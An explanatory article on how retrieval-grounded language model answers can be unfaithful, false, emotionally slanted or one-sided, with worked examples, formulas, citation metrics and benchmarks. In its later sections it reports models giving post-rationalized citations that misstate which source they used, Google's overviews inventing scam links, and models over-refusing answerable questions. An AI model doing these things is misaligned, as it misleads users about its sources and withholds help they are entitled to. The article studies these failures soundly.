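# Why language models that answer from external sources can still be false or emotionally slanted

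## What grounding is and how a grounded answer can fail

A large language model writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. When a user asks it a question and supplies nothing else, the model can draw only on what its training left in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge; memory is a shorter word for it. Grounding adds a second supply. A person or a program puts text before the model at the time of the question, perhaps search results or an uploaded file, and the model answers from that text. Each piece of it is a source passage. (Roboticists and computer-vision researchers use "grounding" for other things, such as tying a phrase to a region of an image.)

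The most common form of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds the passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to reduce three problems with models that rely on memory alone: their stored knowledge is hard to revise, the sources of their predictions are hard to see, and they may produce "hallucinations", which are fluent but unsupported statements.

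### From a question to a cited answer

The system needs a collection to search before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues cut every article in a Wikipedia snapshot into 100-word chunks, 21 million in total. One neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. A second network turned each incoming question into the same kind of vector, and the system looked for the chunks whose vectors had the highest inner product with it. The inner product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Training had adjusted the networks so that chunks likely to contain the answer scored high.

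Newer products add a step before the search. Google's developer guide to grounding with Google Search describes a model that first judges whether a search would improve the answer and then writes one or more queries itself, so the search engine may not receive the user's own words.

The system then keeps the top-ranked passages and drops the rest. Lewis and colleagues kept five or ten during training. Some systems rank the candidates again with another model, but *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this second ranking also aims for relevance to the question.

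Next, the program joins the selected passages to the question in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. Developers often add an instruction to answer only from the passages. The model then writes its answer with all of this in view, and the 2020 paper sets out the arithmetic. Let x stand for the question, z for a passage and y for an answer. One version of the system computes

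p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

and sums over the selected passages. The first factor is the retriever's score for the passage, turned into a probability. The second is the probability that the model writes y when it has both the question and that passage before it. An answer therefore does well when highly ranked passages make it likely. The second factor also depends on the model's parameters, so memory stays at work even while the model reads. Many current systems put all the passages into one prompt and do without the sum, but they too mix what the passages contain with what the model has stored.

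The last step is to add citations. Along with the answer, Google's system returns a record that links each stretch of text, marked by its first and last character, to one or more web pages. The developer can turn those links into the small numbers that readers see. Readers can use a link to find the source, but it doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence.

Google lists greater factual accuracy first among the benefits of grounding, reasoning that answers based on real-world information will contain fewer hallucinations. The law-review article *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes the same hope, but notes that grounding doesn't guarantee the model will portray its sources correctly, and that poor sources lead to poor answers. A grounded answer can also fail through emotional wording or one-sided coverage, even when every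 statement in it is true.

### Faithfulness, factual accuracy, tone and balance

An answer is faithful when the source passages support its claims. This property is also called factual consistency or groundedness. A faithful answer can still be false, because the passages may be false. A reader can check faithfulness by comparing the answer with the passages, without knowing anything else about the subject.

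Some researchers use a stricter definition. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (2023) counts a response as truly grounded only if it uses all the necessary knowledge in the supplied text and adds nothing from outside. In the paper's example, a personnel department gives a model job applicants' résumés and asks about their qualifications. Leaving out something essential about an applicant harms that person, while adding a qualification from the model's memory harms everyone else who applied.

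Sometimes the supplied passages do not contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful model as one that answers when the text is sufficient and otherwise abstains, for instance by writing "I don't know". The paper calls answering without sufficient text over-answering, and refusing despite sufficient text over-abstention. A correct answer still counts as over-answering if the text was insufficient, because the model answered from memory when the task was to use the text.

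Factual accuracy, by contrast, is whether the claims are true of the world. Judging it requires evidence from outside the system, which may be hard to find or open to dispute. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, distinguishes hallucination from factuality by what the output is checked against. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

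Neutrality covers both tone and balance, which people easily confuse. An answer is neutral in tone if its wording adds no anger, contempt, alarm or enthusiasm, and it is balanced if it presents the positions in a dispute fairly. An answer can have either property without the other. For example, a calmly worded answer can leave out one side of a dispute.

Tone enters a grounded answer along with the facts. *TA-RAG* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) argues for attention to tone in the design of these systems because retrieved documents "are not neutral information containers". Each document carries the tone of its source into the prompt before the model starts writing. The paper is mostly concerned with cold or official language. For example, a clinical guideline may contain the phrase "HIV patient", and a support service that repeats it will be faithful and accurate while using a term that the United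 Nations AIDS programme discourages in favour of "person living with HIV". Angry or mocking text can enter in the same way. *Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024) explains why this was easy to overlook for a time: most tests of RAG take their passages from Wikipedia-like prose, whereas a search of the open internet also returns sarcasm and strong feeling.

An answer needs balance only where a real dispute exists, so a question such as whether the Earth is round doesn't call for it. Yang and colleagues consider only questions that have no single accepted answer and have genuine arguments on both sides. For such a question, a search may return passages that are all relevant but all argue for the same side. A model that follows them closely will then write an answer that is faithful to its sources, and possibly true, but leaves the reader unaware of the other side.

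### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew a distinction that researchers still use. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, they studied programs that condense a news article into one sentence, and they called any part of a summary that the article does not support a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article. For example, one article about the race for mayor of London named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate, and a summary called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the article does not contain. Another summary of the same article called Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", though no Nigel appears in it.

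Later papers mostly use a sharper wording. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives a version from 2023, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Both are failures of faithfulness. For grounded answers, it is simplest to use "hallucination" for any claim that the source passages do not support, and to say "contradiction" or "addition" where the difference matters. A false claim that the passages do support is then a repeated falsehood rather than a hallucination.

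An addition can also be true. One summary in the 2020 study correctly dated the London election to 2016, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and were willing to accept such additions if they improved the summary. They noted that researchers had not agreed on whether to accept them. The disagreement is partly about the summary's purpose, since background knowledge helps the reader of a sports report but can do damage in a summary of a contract.

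Papers define hallucination differently, so it helps to check the definitions in each one. Bang and colleagues keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but change what they cover. They call a hallucination extrinsic when the output does not fit the model's training data, and they count unsupported additions to a supplied text as intrinsic. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) instead distinguish "factuality hallucination", which departs from real-world facts, from "faithfulness hallucination", which departs from the input. Factuality hallucination is inaccuracy in plainer terms, and it would include a falsehood repeated from the input.

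### One passage, five answers

The following example is invented, the town included. A search returns a single unsigned post from a local website:

> They've actually done it. On 3 March this spineless council shut Millbrook Pool, and its excuse is a £900,000 repair bill. Our kids have lost their swimming lessons and parents are livid. Now the council has the nerve to tell us the savings will keep the library open. Shame on the lot of them!

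Suppose the repairs would really cost £400,000 and everything else the post reports is true. A user asks five models why the council closed the pool and what people think of the decision.

1. The council closed the pool on 3 March because of the cost of repairs. Parents object that their children have lost swimming lessons. The council replies that the savings will keep the library open.
2. The council closed the pool on 3 March because of the cost of repairs, after an inspector found cracks in the roof. Parents object that their children have lost swimming lessons. The council replies that the savings will keep the library open.
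3. The council closed the pool on 3 March because repairs would cost £900,000. Parents object that their children have lost swimming lessons. The council replies that the savings will keep the library open.
4. The spineless council shut the pool on 3 March, and its excuse was the cost of repairs. Livid parents object that their children have lost swimming lessons. The council has the nerve to reply that the savings will keep the library open.
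5. The council closed the pool on 3 March because of the cost of repairs. Parents object that their children have lost swimming lessons.

| Answer | Faithful? | Accurate? | Neutral in tone? | Balanced? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| 2 | no | no | yes | yes | hallucination (an addition) |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | repeated falsehood |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | tone transfer |
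| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | one-sided coverage |

A checker who had only the post would object only to the inspector in answer 2, unless the check also covered omissions. If the checker also had the council's accounts, they would reject the £900,000 figure too. Answers 4 and 5 would still pass, because neither contains a false statement.

Answer 4 is faulty because it states the insult in the model's own voice. If the model had written that a local resident calls the council spineless, it would have reported the anger correctly. Tone transfer occurs when an answer adopts the emotional wording of a passage as its own instead of reporting it.

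The model is at fault in answer 5, because the post, though furious, does mention the library. If a milder post had left the library out, a careful model could have written the same words. The answer would serve the reader just as badly, but the cause would be what the search returned.

Answer 1 omits the false figure but doesn't correct it. A sixth model might have the true estimate in memory and write £400,000. Its answer would be accurate but would contain a hallucination by the definition above. That would be a fault if the user wants to know what the post claims, which is £900,000, but not if the user is deciding how to vote and needs the real cost.

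### Sycophancy to context

The wording of answer 3 does not show why the model wrote £900,000. One possible explanation is that models tend to believe what they are shown. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides terms for describing this more precisely. In-context updating means that a model revises its answer because of information in its input. This is often just what the user wants, as when a document corrects an outdated fact. In factual sycophancy, the information is the user's own mistaken belief, and the model endorses a claim that it would otherwise reject. Sycophancy to context is the broader fault of giving a claim in the input more weight than the evidence for it warrants, whoever makes the claim. Suppose that the third model, like the sixth, had £400,000 in memory. The post would then contradict the model's memory, which is called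 a knowledge conflict, and a model that adopted the figure from one furious, unsigned post would have trusted it too much. If the £900,000 had come from an official building survey, adopting it would have been warranted even though the figure was wrong, because Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model makes it. Experiments described later test this explanation by varying who makes a claim and how well supported it looks.

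## The argument: why following a source does not make an answer true or balanced

How much grounding helps over many questions depends on how often the sources are right and how often the model would have been right without them.

### Accuracy: a source has to beat memory

Suppose that a model follows its source passage in a share a of its answers and answers from memory in the rest. If the source is right with probability s and memory with probability m, then

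accuracy = a·s + (1 − a)·m

Suppose, for illustration, that the model follows its source 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and is right 70% of the time when it answers from memory (m = 0.7). With a source that is right 95% of the time, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.925, far better than the 0.7 it gets from memory alone. With a source that is right 60% of the time, its accuracy falls to 0.61, and the user would have done better without the search, even though the model follows its source just as often.

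The formula is equivalent to m + a(s − m), so grounding raises accuracy exactly when s is greater than m, and a only sets the size of the gain or loss. The model's memory contains almost nothing about recent events, so even a mediocre source improves accuracy there. The same source lowers accuracy on a question that the model already answers well.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a similar condition in *Decide Then Retrieve*. A system should search only if the chance of retrieving correct passages, multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from them, exceeds the chance of answering correctly from memory. They tested two sizes of an older open model, Qwen2.5, on five sets of questions. Retrieval raised the average share of exactly matching answers from 23% to 36% for the smaller model, but only from 32% to 39% for the larger one. On one set, the larger model's share fell from 25.4%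 to 22.9%, although a more lenient score for partial matches rose slightly.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive a more general threshold. Let G be the model's accuracy without a source, P⁺ its accuracy when the source proposes a correct answer, and P⁻ its accuracy when the source proposes a wrong one. As long as P⁺ is greater than P⁻, consulting the source pays when its reliability exceeds

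(G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

With a fixed follow rate, this fraction reduces to m. In a study of twelve models, the same evidence could improve weaker models and harm stronger ones.

The simple formula assumes independence: whether the model follows the source has nothing to do with whether the source, or the model's memory, is right on that question. A model that follows selectively breaks the assumption, and can do better. Take the poor source again (s = 0.6, m = 0.7), let its errors be unrelated to those of memory, and suppose that the model follows 95% of the correct passages but only 50% of the wrong ones. Accuracy is then

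0.6 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7) + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.73

which is slightly better than memory alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the underlying skill situated faithfulness. A model with this skill sets its trust in a passage by its confidence in both the passage and its own knowledge. The models they tested in 2024 mostly lacked it and relied too much on the supplied text, whether or not it was correct.

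Even perfect selection between source and memory fails when both are wrong. In the illustration, this happens in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases, so the best possible accuracy is 0.88. If the model learned from the same web pages that the search returns, its memory and the source will share more mistakes. If every memory error coincided with a source error, the best possible accuracy would drop to 0.70, and the search would add nothing. Selection can also favor wrong answers. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, where the answer is 127. Their models were more likely to accept a wrong value like this when it matched a mistake they were already prone to make.

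### Weight of evidence: copies that look like confirmation

The probability s is an average over many claims. A model's belief in a particular claim should also depend on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims are true, so each has a prior probability of 0.1. A source that is right 90% of the time will assert 90 of the 100 true claims and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 false ones. Half of its assertions are therefore true, so a model that reads one of them should raise its belief in that claim from 0.1 to 0.5.

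Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds. The prior odds that the claim is true are 1 to 9. The source is nine times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one, so its assertion multiplies the odds by 9 and makes them even.

Now suppose the search returns three pages with the claim, two of them copied from the first. A model that counts them as independent multiplies the odds by 9 three times and reaches 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. Three writers who had each checked the claim separately would justify that confidence. But the copies repeat any error the first writer made, so they add no evidence and the probability should still be 0.5.

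Web search makes it easy to mistake copies for independent confirmation. A retriever ranks pages by their relevance to the question, and a copy is as relevant as the original, so the two tend to be retrieved together. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true rate is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and would have missed many copies. Of 150 matches examined, 27 were false, mostly because of shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing the boilerplate left the overall figure unchanged. Most of the real copies were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with one owner, or syndicated pieces, which a reader or a model can hardly tell from the different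 mastheads.

The same researchers then tested whether repetition persuades models. They wrote false claims about invented people, so that the models had nothing in memory to compare them with, and showed either one report or three identical reports from different outlets. Repetition had a large effect on two small models. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three, and phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already accepted 93% after one report. Ten copies persuaded the small models less often than three, so they weren't simply multiplying the odds with each copy.

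Telling the models about the copying did not reliably help. When a note explained that all three reports were reprints of one wire story, the small models' answers hardly changed. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, even though it had accepted most claims when given a single report without a note.

Many pages are neither copies nor fully independent. Two reporters may attend the same press conference and make some mistakes in common. For numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for what such sources are worth. If the errors have correlation ρ, then k sources count for

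k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Three exact copies (ρ = 1) count for one, and three sources with a correlation of 0.5 count for one and a half.

The instruction to "count each source once" is therefore risky. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and enough information to calculate the correct probability. In one condition, the errors in a source's three reports were independent, so each report added evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that condition, but more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

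### Selection: true arguments from one side

Suppose there are ten true and equally strong arguments about a proposed road toll, five for and five against. The search returns only five passages, with four arguments for the toll and one against. A faithful summary keeps that imbalance. Every sentence in it is true and supported by the passages, but it gives the reader the false impression that the arguments mostly favour the toll.

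Chance alone can produce a one-sided selection. If the system drew five of the ten arguments at random, with five on each side, at least four would come from the same side in 52 of the 252 possible draws, or about 21% of the time. Real searches can also favor one side because it publishes more, because other sites copy its pages more often, or because the user phrases the question in its vocabulary.

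Yang and colleagues explain why two obvious remedies for one-sided retrieval fall short. Choosing passages that differ from one another does not ensure balance, because four passages on the same side can use different arguments and wording. Telling the model to be fair does not supply the passages that the search left out. The model might add the missing arguments from memory, but under a strict definition of faithfulness those additions would be hallucinations, even if they were true. It could instead warn the reader that the passages mostly favour the toll, a statement the passages support. But that only works if the model recognises that the search caused the imbalance, and in some disputes one side really does have four times as much to say.

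### Tone: when wording is evidence

Emotional wording should change the probability a model assigns to a claim in only two situations. The first is when the wording predicts how reliable the source is. Kawada and Kellis show that for a reader who follows Bayes' rule, features such as wording, format and claimed origin matter only for what they indicate about the source's reliability. Suppose, again for illustration, that calm posts on a local website are right 90% of the time and furious ones 70%. A claim with a prior probability of 0.1 then rises to 0.5 if the post is calm, but only to about 0.21 if it is furious. If furious posts were right as often as calm ones, the anger should make no difference.

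Wording also matters when it changes the meaning. If someone writes "Another triumph for the council" under the news that a pool has closed, they are probably being sarcastic, and a model that reads the comment literally will report the opposite of what they think.

It may be sensible for the model to discount the furious post about Millbrook Pool, or to report the post's anger when a user asks how residents feel. The model has no reason to write angrily itself in either case, because calling the council spineless in its own voice adds no information about the repair bill or the residents.

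### Resisting falsehoods and accepting corrections

Making a model rely less on its sources, which means lowering a in the accuracy formula, helps when the source is poor but hurts when it is good. With memory still at 0.7, cutting a from 0.9 to 0.3 raises accuracy with the poor source from 0.61 to 0.67 but lowers accuracy with the good source from 0.925 to 0.775. The model accepts fewer falsehoods but also fewer corrections, including corrections to facts that have changed since its training. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in experiments that a later section covers.

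A model can avoid this problem by following correct passages more often than wrong ones, but recognising errors is not enough to make it do so. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge proposed answers in isolation, then showed them the same answers as outside suggestions. On logic puzzles, after correctly rejecting an answer, models still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time, so their ability to spot the error had little influence on what they wrote.

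Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, because judging it by the outcome would penalise a model for lacking information it could not have used. In the example with a prior of 0.1, a model that moves to 0.5 on the evidence of one good source has updated correctly, even if the claim proves false. Moving to 0.99 after recognising that three pages are copies would be a mistake whether or not the claim proves true. If the system had removed the bylines that would have revealed the copying, the error would come from the system rather than the model's reasoning.

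Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard and don't assume that models actually reason this way. The rule is hard to apply outside invented examples, because nobody can say exactly how reliable an unsigned post is. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise should carry, and suggest that it depends on the system's role and the stakes.

### The defence that the system only reports its sources

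A defender of grounding can reply that this asks too much, because a grounded system is meant to report what its sources contain, and readers can judge the sources for themselves. This approach has the advantage that the model does not have to decide what is true, and checkers can do their work without settling every dispute. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) builds an evaluation framework on this idea, in which human annotators judge whether identified sources support a model's statements. A faithful report of the source is also often what the user wants, as with the summary of a contract.

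The defence holds when the answer attributes its claims. "A local post puts the repair bill at £900,000" is true even if the bill would be £400,000, because the sentence is about the post. Attribution also lets a model report an insult without adopting it. It helps less with repeated sources and one-sided selection. "Three newspapers report" suggests three separate confirmations even if all three printed the same agency story, and an answer that gives four arguments for one side and one for the other is just as lopsided when all five are attributed.

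The defence fails when the model writes "Repairs would cost £900,000" in its own voice. That sentence makes a false claim about the repairs. A link after it shows where the figure came from, but the model is still making the claim itself.

The Munich Regional Court I rejected a version of this defence in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google argued it had not adopted third-party content as its own and that users could check the links. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court pointed out that the system rewrites results "in its own words and according to its own structure", and that one overview had opened by confirming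 that a company was known for dubious practices. The court compared such overviews to newspaper teasers, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the article.

The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the scams. The overviews had hallucinated the connection, so the court did not have to decide who is responsible for a summary that accurately repeats a false page.

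## Measuring whether an answer matches its sources

Anyone who opened the linked pages in the Munich case could see that Google's overview had invented the connection to the scams. To compare models, researchers have to repeat that check on thousands of answers and turn the results into a score.

### Splitting, comparing and counting

The standard procedure starts by splitting the answer into single claims, often using a language model. The sentence "The council closed the pool on 3 March because repairs would cost £900,000" contains at least three: the council closed the pool, it did so on 3 March, and it did so because repairs would cost £900,000. If the source passage gave the date as 4 March, a checker who scored each claim could reject just the date instead of having to accept or reject the whole sentence.

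Each claim has to make sense by itself before it can be compared with a source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, give the example of an answer about the emperor penguin with a citation attached to the single word "tallest". The checker first has to recover the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, and then compare it with the cited document.

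A program then compares each claim with the source passages. It may use an entailment model, a network trained to take two texts and estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The passage goes in as the first text and the claim as the second. (Papers usually call this task natural language inference, or NLI.) The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that reads both texts and picks a label according to written instructions. Either way, each claim ends up as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and the score is the supported share:

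faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The other two labels correspond to the two kinds of hallucination, contradictions and additions, and it is useful to have their shares separately.

The score is the share of an answer's claims that its sources support, so adding supported claims raises it even if the unsupported ones remain. An answer with four claims, one of them unsupported, scores 0.75. If the model adds four claims copied from the source, the score rises to 0.875.

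Some tools, such as HHEM, a detector from the software company Vectara, score the whole output without splitting it, giving it one number between 0 (hallucination) and 1 (consistent). According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Vectara recommends 0.5 as the threshold for calling an output consistent. This is quick, but the reader can't tell from a single number which sentence to distrust.

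### An answer with eight claims

Suppose a user uploads an old leaflet about a town library and asks for a description. The model's answer contains eight claims.

| Claim in the answer | In the leaflet | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1962 | the same | supported | yes |
| It has three floors | the same | supported | yes |
| It lends tools as well as books | the same | supported | yes |
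| It closes on Sundays | the same | supported | yes |
| It holds 80,000 books | the same | supported | no, 60,000 |
| Jane Holt designed it | the same | supported | no, Joan Hart did |
| Membership is free | membership costs £5 a year | contradicted | yes |
| It has a car park | nothing about parking | unsupported | no |

The leaflet supports six of the eight claims, so faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. Five of the eight are true, so factual accuracy is 5/8 = 0.625. The answer repeats the leaflet's errors about the book count and the architect. The claim about free membership is true but counts as a hallucination because the leaflet doesn't support it.

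Suppose that another model follows the leaflet more closely, repeating the £5 fee and leaving out the car park. The leaflet supports all seven of its claims, so its faithfulness is 1. Only four of the seven are true, so its accuracy is about 0.57, lower than before. No entailment model could detect this drop in accuracy from the leaflet alone.

### Whether a citation supports its sentence

When an answer has citations, the checker can test whether the cited passage itself supports the statement, rather than whether anything in the supplied text does. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, use an entailment model to compute two common measures of this. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support,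 so it falls when a model adds unnecessary citations.

Take an answer of four sentences. One cites three passages, of which one supports it and two are irrelevant. Two sentences cite one supporting passage each, and the remaining sentence has no citation. Three of the four sentences have support, so recall is 0.75. Three of the five citations contribute, so precision is 0.6. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

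F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is about 0.67. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a model gains little by citing every passage after every sentence.

Some sentences are supported only by two sources together. For example, "The library is older than the pool" might cite one page for the library's opening date and another for the pool's. A fair checker therefore reads the cited passages together when it computes recall, and for precision it also tests whether the sentence would still be supported without each passage. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes the same difficulty in long AI-written research reports, where a sentence may depend on the surrounding report for context or make a comparison that no single source makes.

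Citation scores can also be high when the citations don't support what the user asked about. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character named Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the word "novel" and to the title, which the user had supplied, and none to the answer, "three months". An average over all the citations would give full weight to those five, even though they don't help answer the question.

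### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation may support a sentence without showing where the sentence came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the claim. This is stricter than the faithfulness scored above, which concerns only support. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital may take the answer "Berlin" from a retrieved document, or it may produce the answer from memory and then look for a document that supports it, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and link in both cases.

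A model may cite good sources for an answer it would have written without them. This matters little to a reader who only wants confirmation, since the document does support the claim, but it matters more to a reader who trusts the answer because its sources are good. A model that searches for agreement may also cite a passage that contains the right words but doesn't support the claim, such as a page on Berlin's nightlife cited for some other fact about the city.

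Comparing an answer with a cited document can show whether the document supports the answer, but not whether it influenced the model, so Wallat and colleagues tested influence by altering the documents. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to base its answers on supplied documents, and gave it real questions with five retrieved Wikipedia passages each. After the model answered, they copied a short cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens (words or parts of words), to the end of another document and asked again. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage from Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited Nixon's speech, along with two other passages, for the statement that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films.

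The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated search. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

The "up to 57%" of citations that the paper's abstract describes as lacking faithfulness is the share of planted documents that the model cited under the conditions that most encouraged it to do so. It does not measure the share of the model's ordinary citations that are post-rationalized. Command R+ also cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted one without dropping a genuine source, as it did with the Nixon speech. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), the study's preprint, also acknowledges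 assuming that inserting the phrase does not itself change how the model arrives at its answer. Checking that would require looking at the model's internal states.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a source with a planted phrase only in place of the original source. In their example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, though the Ledger article was still there.

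This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with passages from the wider web. These rates are far below 57%, but they don't show that the smaller model's citations are more faithful, because the two studies used different models, citation formats and counting methods.

Khan and Bhuyan also asked how often the model would have cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. For a retrieved passage that the model had left uncited, the rate is zero, because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the rate is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, because the researchers chose these passages from those the model had cited. By the same count,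 the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high figure does not show that the planted words caused the citations.

The same study tested three search agents that other groups had trained from this Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was about 3 percentage points worse on the web passages. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches. Still, the result fits the training, which did not penalize citing the wrong passage.

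In all these planting tests, a model that cites the planted phrase might instead be following its instruction to answer from the passages, because the words of the claim do appear in the document. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but have not checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often it applies.

### Credit for declining to answer

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making no claims at all, so a measure of grounded answers has to penalise over-abstention as well as over-answering. Monperrus, a researcher, tested models on facts about himself without supplying any documents. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. He accepted the statement as correct but called the missing biography a different kind of failure.

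Song and colleagues label each question as answerable or unanswerable before any model responds. Using a reference answer divided into claims, they count a question as answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one of those claims. Otherwise, the correct response is a refusal. They then calculate one F1 score for answering and another for refusing, and average the two.

Suppose 60 of 100 questions are answerable. A model answers 70 questions, including 55 of the answerable ones, and refuses 30, including 25 of the 40 it should refuse. Its F1 is about 0.85 for answering and 0.71 for refusing, averaging 0.78. A model that answered everything would score 0.75 for answering and 0 for refusing, averaging 0.375. A model that refused everything would average about 0.29.

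Correctness scores need a similar adjustment. If the reference answer has four claims and the documents contain only two, a model that sticks to the documents can find at most half of them. A model that supplies the other two from memory would score higher on a simple count, even though it ignored its instructions. Song and colleagues therefore count only the reference claims that the documents contain. Both models then get full marks for correctness, because the claims added from memory don't count.

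Their overall measure, Trust-Score, is the average of three F1 scores:

Trust-Score = (F1 for answering or refusing + F1 for correctness + F1 for citations) / 3

The equal weights are a choice, and an organisation that wants a system for medical leaflets might care far more about wrongful answers than about redundant links. The low bar for "answerable" is also a choice. The model must answer even when the documents contain only one of four needed claims.

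By this measure, even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strong models in 2024, did poorly because they relied heavily on memory. Prompts meant to keep models to the documents tended to make them refuse too much or answer too much. Training worked better. Song and colleagues collected bad examples by giving a small fine-tuned model combinations of questions and documents designed to provoke mistakes. In about 32% of some 41,000 faulty responses, the model answered when it should have refused, and in about 21% it refused when it should have answered. The researchers then trained models to prefer good responses over 19,000 of these bad ones. The resulting Trust-Scores were substantially higher than those of competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and test set.

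### The main benchmarks and their scores

RAGTruth and FaithBench are mainly for testing automatic detectors. RAGTruth is a collection of responses that models wrote from supplied text, in which human annotators marked the parts that the text did not support. FaithBench is a similar collection of summaries that focuses on hard cases, where automatic detectors had disagreed. A developer can run a new detector on either collection and count how many of the human marks it reproduces.

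FACTS Grounding, by contrast, ranks the models that write the answers. Google DeepMind (2024) built it from 1,719 examples, each with a document and a request that the model should fulfil using only that document. Language models judge the answers. They first discard those that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence, and then check the rest against the document. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest of the nine models on the first leaderboard, at 83.6%.

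A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) included a revised version, FACTS Grounding v2, in a suite of four benchmarks. The other three test what models know from memory, how well they use web search and how well they answer questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the paper on the suite, gives accuracy averaged over a public and a private set of questions. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall with 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8.

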